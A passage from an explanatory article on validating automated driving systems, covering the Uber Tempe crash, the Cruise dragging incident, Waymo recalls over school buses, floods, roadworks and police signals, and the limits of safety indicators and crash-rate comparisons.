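Simulation could supply the missing encounters, but it would have to produce realistic sensor data, because an end-to-end model can't skip perception and take the true positions of objects as input. The model-car experiments described earlier showed that a simulator can badly mispredict the behaviour of a network that drives directly from camera images, and with errors that large, even millions of simulated encounters would be of little use.

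A failed test is also less informative when nobody can find its cause. If a car with separate modules hits a dummy, engineers can check whether the camera failed to detect it or the planner failed to respond, and then look for other situations that would expose the same weakness. With an end-to-end model, they may know only that the car did not brake. They can retrain the model with more examples, but the results of earlier tests may not hold for the retrained model.

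The EU rules combine tests with documentation from the manufacturer because automated driving systems are complex, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. This doesn't rule out end-to-end systems, but the documentation has to contain stronger evidence than a list of successful drives.

Whole-vehicle tests are enough to reject a car that drives badly, or to accept one if the tolerable failure rate is high enough to measure. A team can check a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters on a test track. But the crossing requires a limit of one in ten million, and confirming that at 95% confidence would take 30 million encounters without a failure.

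## What has driving on public roads revealed about specifications?

Cars in service encounter more situations than any test programme could stage, including some that their developers specified badly or not at all. In the United States, accident investigators publish their findings, and manufacturers must describe safety defects in recall filings. Companies rarely publish their behaviour specifications, so outsiders have to infer them from what the cars did and what the companies changed afterwards.

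### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a pedestrian crossing. The automated system was driving at about 72 km/h, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

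| Seconds before impact | Software classified the woman as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
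| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal, which depended on the object's type. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crossing, and never assigned one to unknown objects. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history.

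The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. When the software first classified her as a bicycle, the car was nearly 50 metres away, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres under Uber's braking limits.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car had to delay braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried about needless braking. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because the design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the emergency began 1.2 seconds before the collision, and the car hit a woman at 63 km/h.

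Removing the delay alone would have helped little. If the car had started to brake at once, with its deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. At 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h.

The fault lay mainly in the specification, since the car largely did what Uber had designed it to do. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber therefore knew about the scenario but had not specified how the car should handle it.

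The software also performed badly, because it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. According to the investigators, the software might have predicted that someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, so correct classification might have saved her. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

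Uber changed all of these rules. The software could now predict that a pedestrian anywhere intended to cross, and it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes fixed the failure in this scenario, though it comes from Uber's own simulation of a single case. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited the cars to 40 km/h on a 1.6-kilometre loop, so it did not immediately test the new rules on the road at the speed of the crash.

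### San Francisco, 2023: the manoeuvre after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

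Cruise had designed the car to respond to a collision either by staying in place or by pulling over out of traffic. A car that has been scraped along the side endangers others if it stays in its lane, but a car with a person underneath must not move. Cruise explained in its recall filing with NHTSA that the system had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and therefore pulled over.

Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the cause, identified three technical errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong, all of which are faults of implementation.

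The specification may also have been at fault. The car had detected a person before the impact, so a requirement to stay still until it had located that person might have prevented the dragging despite all three errors. It is not publicly known whether Cruise had such a requirement. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Exponent's analysis is public only in redacted form.

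The recall covered 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, Cruise updated its supervised test cars over the air and committed to repairing the driverless ones before they returned to service. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the repaired software had been used enough in driverless cars to show whether it worked.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Other drivers have to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, according to The Robot Report.

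Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

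Two sensible requirements conflicted, staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way, and the car wrongly gave priority to the second. A rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed would have to rank staying stopped higher, and Waymo's remedy made that change. The wrong ranking was probably older than the August release, because the features that prevent obstruction already existed, but it did no visible harm until engineers altered a different part of the software. Waymo has not published its requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether the requirements contained the wrong ranking or only the code did.

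Waymo installed the fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said the cars now handled these encounters better than human drivers, and it declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as preliminary. A person made the mistake this time, but Waymo's design evidently let the car proceed on that answer while the arms were still out.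 The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected their final report to take 12 to 24 months.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the remedy. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

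The remedy was therefore incomplete, but it may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, and much more time has passed since. If the weekly number of incidents had then fallen by 70% and NHTSA had counted for another 40 weeks, 57% of the incidents would still have come after the remedy. The total number of incidents is not public, nor is the number of buses for which the cars stopped correctly. Waymo's figure is also weak evidence, because a car gets a citation only if someone reports the incident and the police act.

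### Floods, closed lanes and police officers

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026 that concern how its cars behave.

| Filed | Vehicles | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | Keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, until a final remedy is ready |
| July | 3,871 | Driving at speed into motorway roadworks | Recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down |
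| November | 4,488 | Entering closed motorway lanes and driving on | No motorway driving until a remedy is ready |
| November | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals from police | Software update, completed on 6 November |

The flood case points most clearly to a problem with the specification. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 64 km/h limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and carried on at reduced speed. The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so a better sensor would not have changed the outcome. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day.

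The cause of the roadworks incidents is less certain. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs, five of them on the same day. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The first would be a wrong ranking of requirements, as in the school-bus case, and the second would be a limit of performance. The remedy addressed both possible causes.

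All affected cars had the new software by 29 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's motorways because of "recurring incursions", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo stopped using motorways in the rest of the country too. The new software did not solve the problem, and nobody can say whether it made the problem rarer without a count of the roadworks that the cars passed correctly.

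The recall over hand signals followed a collision. The car had obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would assume that an order to stop still holds when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. The public accounts fit two explanations. Waymo may never have specified how long such an order lasts, or the software may have lost track of the officer, much as Uber's software lost track of the pedestrian.

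### From the road back to the specification

ISO expects developers to keep finding problems like these after release. Under Clause 13 of ISO 21448, they monitor the cars in use, look for hazards and triggering conditions that the earlier analysis missed, and judge whether the risk is still acceptable. If it isn't, they change the function or restrict its use.

The school-bus recall shows how long a round of this process can take. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the last car received the remedy eight weeks after the first event. NHTSA puts the fleet's driving at two million miles a week, which comes to about 16 million miles (26 million kilometres) over those eight weeks.

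Crash reports would have missed the cars that passed school buses in Austin, because no car hit anyone. Cameras on the buses recorded what the cars did. By contrast, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, NHTSA learned of it the same day, and the written report that its standing order required followed five days later.

Under UN Regulation 185, manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles in service and report to the authorities. In October 2026 the European Commission submitted candidate amendments to the regulation on safety management and in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Kingdom asked what a manufacturer has to report after a car has brought itself to a mitigated risk condition. In a separate paper it distinguished remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, in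 which the person takes over the driving. It suggested that the working group might need new requirements for what the car does when expected remote support does not arrive. The Austin case raises a different problem, because the car received remote support but that support was wrong.

Reporting also depends on the company's candour. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. By Cruise's account, it did so partly because the company had failed to disclose, at a meeting the day after the crash, that its car had dragged the woman. An authority that knew only of the first impact would have looked for a fault in the braking and left the rule on pulling over unchanged.

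### What safety performance indicators can detect

A safety performance indicator is a measurement a developer tracks to check whether the cars are still as safe as claimed. Lagging indicators count past harm, such as crashes and injuries. Leading indicators count possible warnings, such as near misses and risky driving. Leading indicators are attractive because near misses are far more common than crashes, but they are useful only if they correlate with crashes.

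The European Commission presented a test of this in October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The test used SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers driving their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It examined how well several indicators distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

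AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of crashes that the indicator catches against the share of normal driving that it wrongly flags, at every possible alarm threshold. The area is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway therefore ranks about 88 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and time to collision about 83.

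An indicator with an AUC of 0.883 might catch 80% of crashes while flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 contained a crash, the indicator would raise about 25,000 false alarms for every crash it caught. It would be a poor alarm for single events, but a developer could still use it to notice that a fleet has begun to follow other vehicles more closely.

The study also does not establish whether the indicators predict crashes of an ADS. The drivers in SHRP2 were human, and a gap that is dangerous for a distracted person may be safe for a computer that brakes after 0.3 seconds. The gap also shrinks to zero in any rear-end crash, so the result supports prediction only to the extent that the measurements end well before the impact. A car calculates its indicators from the output of its own sensors and software. Uber's system registered no emergency until 1.2 seconds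 before the collision, so a log of its predicted conflicts would have looked normal until then.

Both indicators would miss most of the specification failures described above, because a car that passes a school bus, enters a closed lane or drives into floodwater may have nothing close ahead of it. To catch these failures, developers need indicators derived from the requirements, such as how often a car passes a school bus per 1,000 encounters.

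Counting school-bus violations requires an exact definition of the event. NHTSA's information request to Waymo included passing a bus that is loading, unloading or finishing either, passing one at any time while its stop arm is out, and passing one that shows signs of preparing to load, such as a stop arm that has begun to extend. A company that counted only passes made while the arm was fully extended would report fewer violations for the same driving.

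The amount of evidence needed can be manageable. Suppose a fleet meets 200 stopped school buses a week. To show with 95% confidence that its cars fail at most once in 1,000 encounters, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take about 15 weeks of term time. This works only if the company records successful encounters as well as failures.

### Low crash rates beside specification failures

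Waymo reports that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers cites in an article about the November recalls. In 2025, Waymo's researchers published the method behind an earlier figure. They compared 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) of driving without a human at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers did.

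Reductions this large are unlikely to be an artefact of the method, but the comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo took part in all of them, owns the cars and supplies the data. Human drivers don't report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the true number. The benchmark is the average driver, which is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Liability claims mostly leave out crashes that were somebody else's fault.

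The results also provide little evidence about deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. A fleet that had driven 100 million miles without a death could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of up to three deaths per 100 million miles.

This is consistent with the recalls, because a dangerous behaviour can be too rare to affect the total. Suppose the fleet that meets 200 stopped buses a week passes one in 20 of them unlawfully, and one such pass in 10,000 seriously injures a child. That is one injured child in 1,000 weeks, during which the fleet would drive two billion miles at two million miles a week. If it had one serious crash per ten million miles from all other causes, it would have 200 in that time, and the child's injury would raise the total by 0.5%. A comparison of crash rates could not detect that difference. Parents would still object,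 and the fleet could fail the condition in ISO 21448 about specific road users.

Crash statistics also reflect the software version in use when they were collected. NHTSA notes that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The release that made its cars drive past school buses came a month later, so those miles provided no information about that fault.

Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so the cars' mistakes vary less than those of human drivers. Of the thirteen roadworks incidents that Waymo listed in its July filing, twelve happened on two days, because several cars met the same closure and responded in the same way. Such clusters violate a validation target's assumption that incidents are independent, so a long period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

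Comparison with human drivers can also mislead when assessing compliance with a single rule. Before Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall, it reviewed how often people pass school buses illegally. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. Waymo's cars may well break this law less often than people do, but that does not exempt them from it.

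Claims Journal reports that California's DMV judged the incidents in closed lanes an imminent hazard because people were working in the lanes the cars had entered, even though the incidents involved no collisions or injuries.
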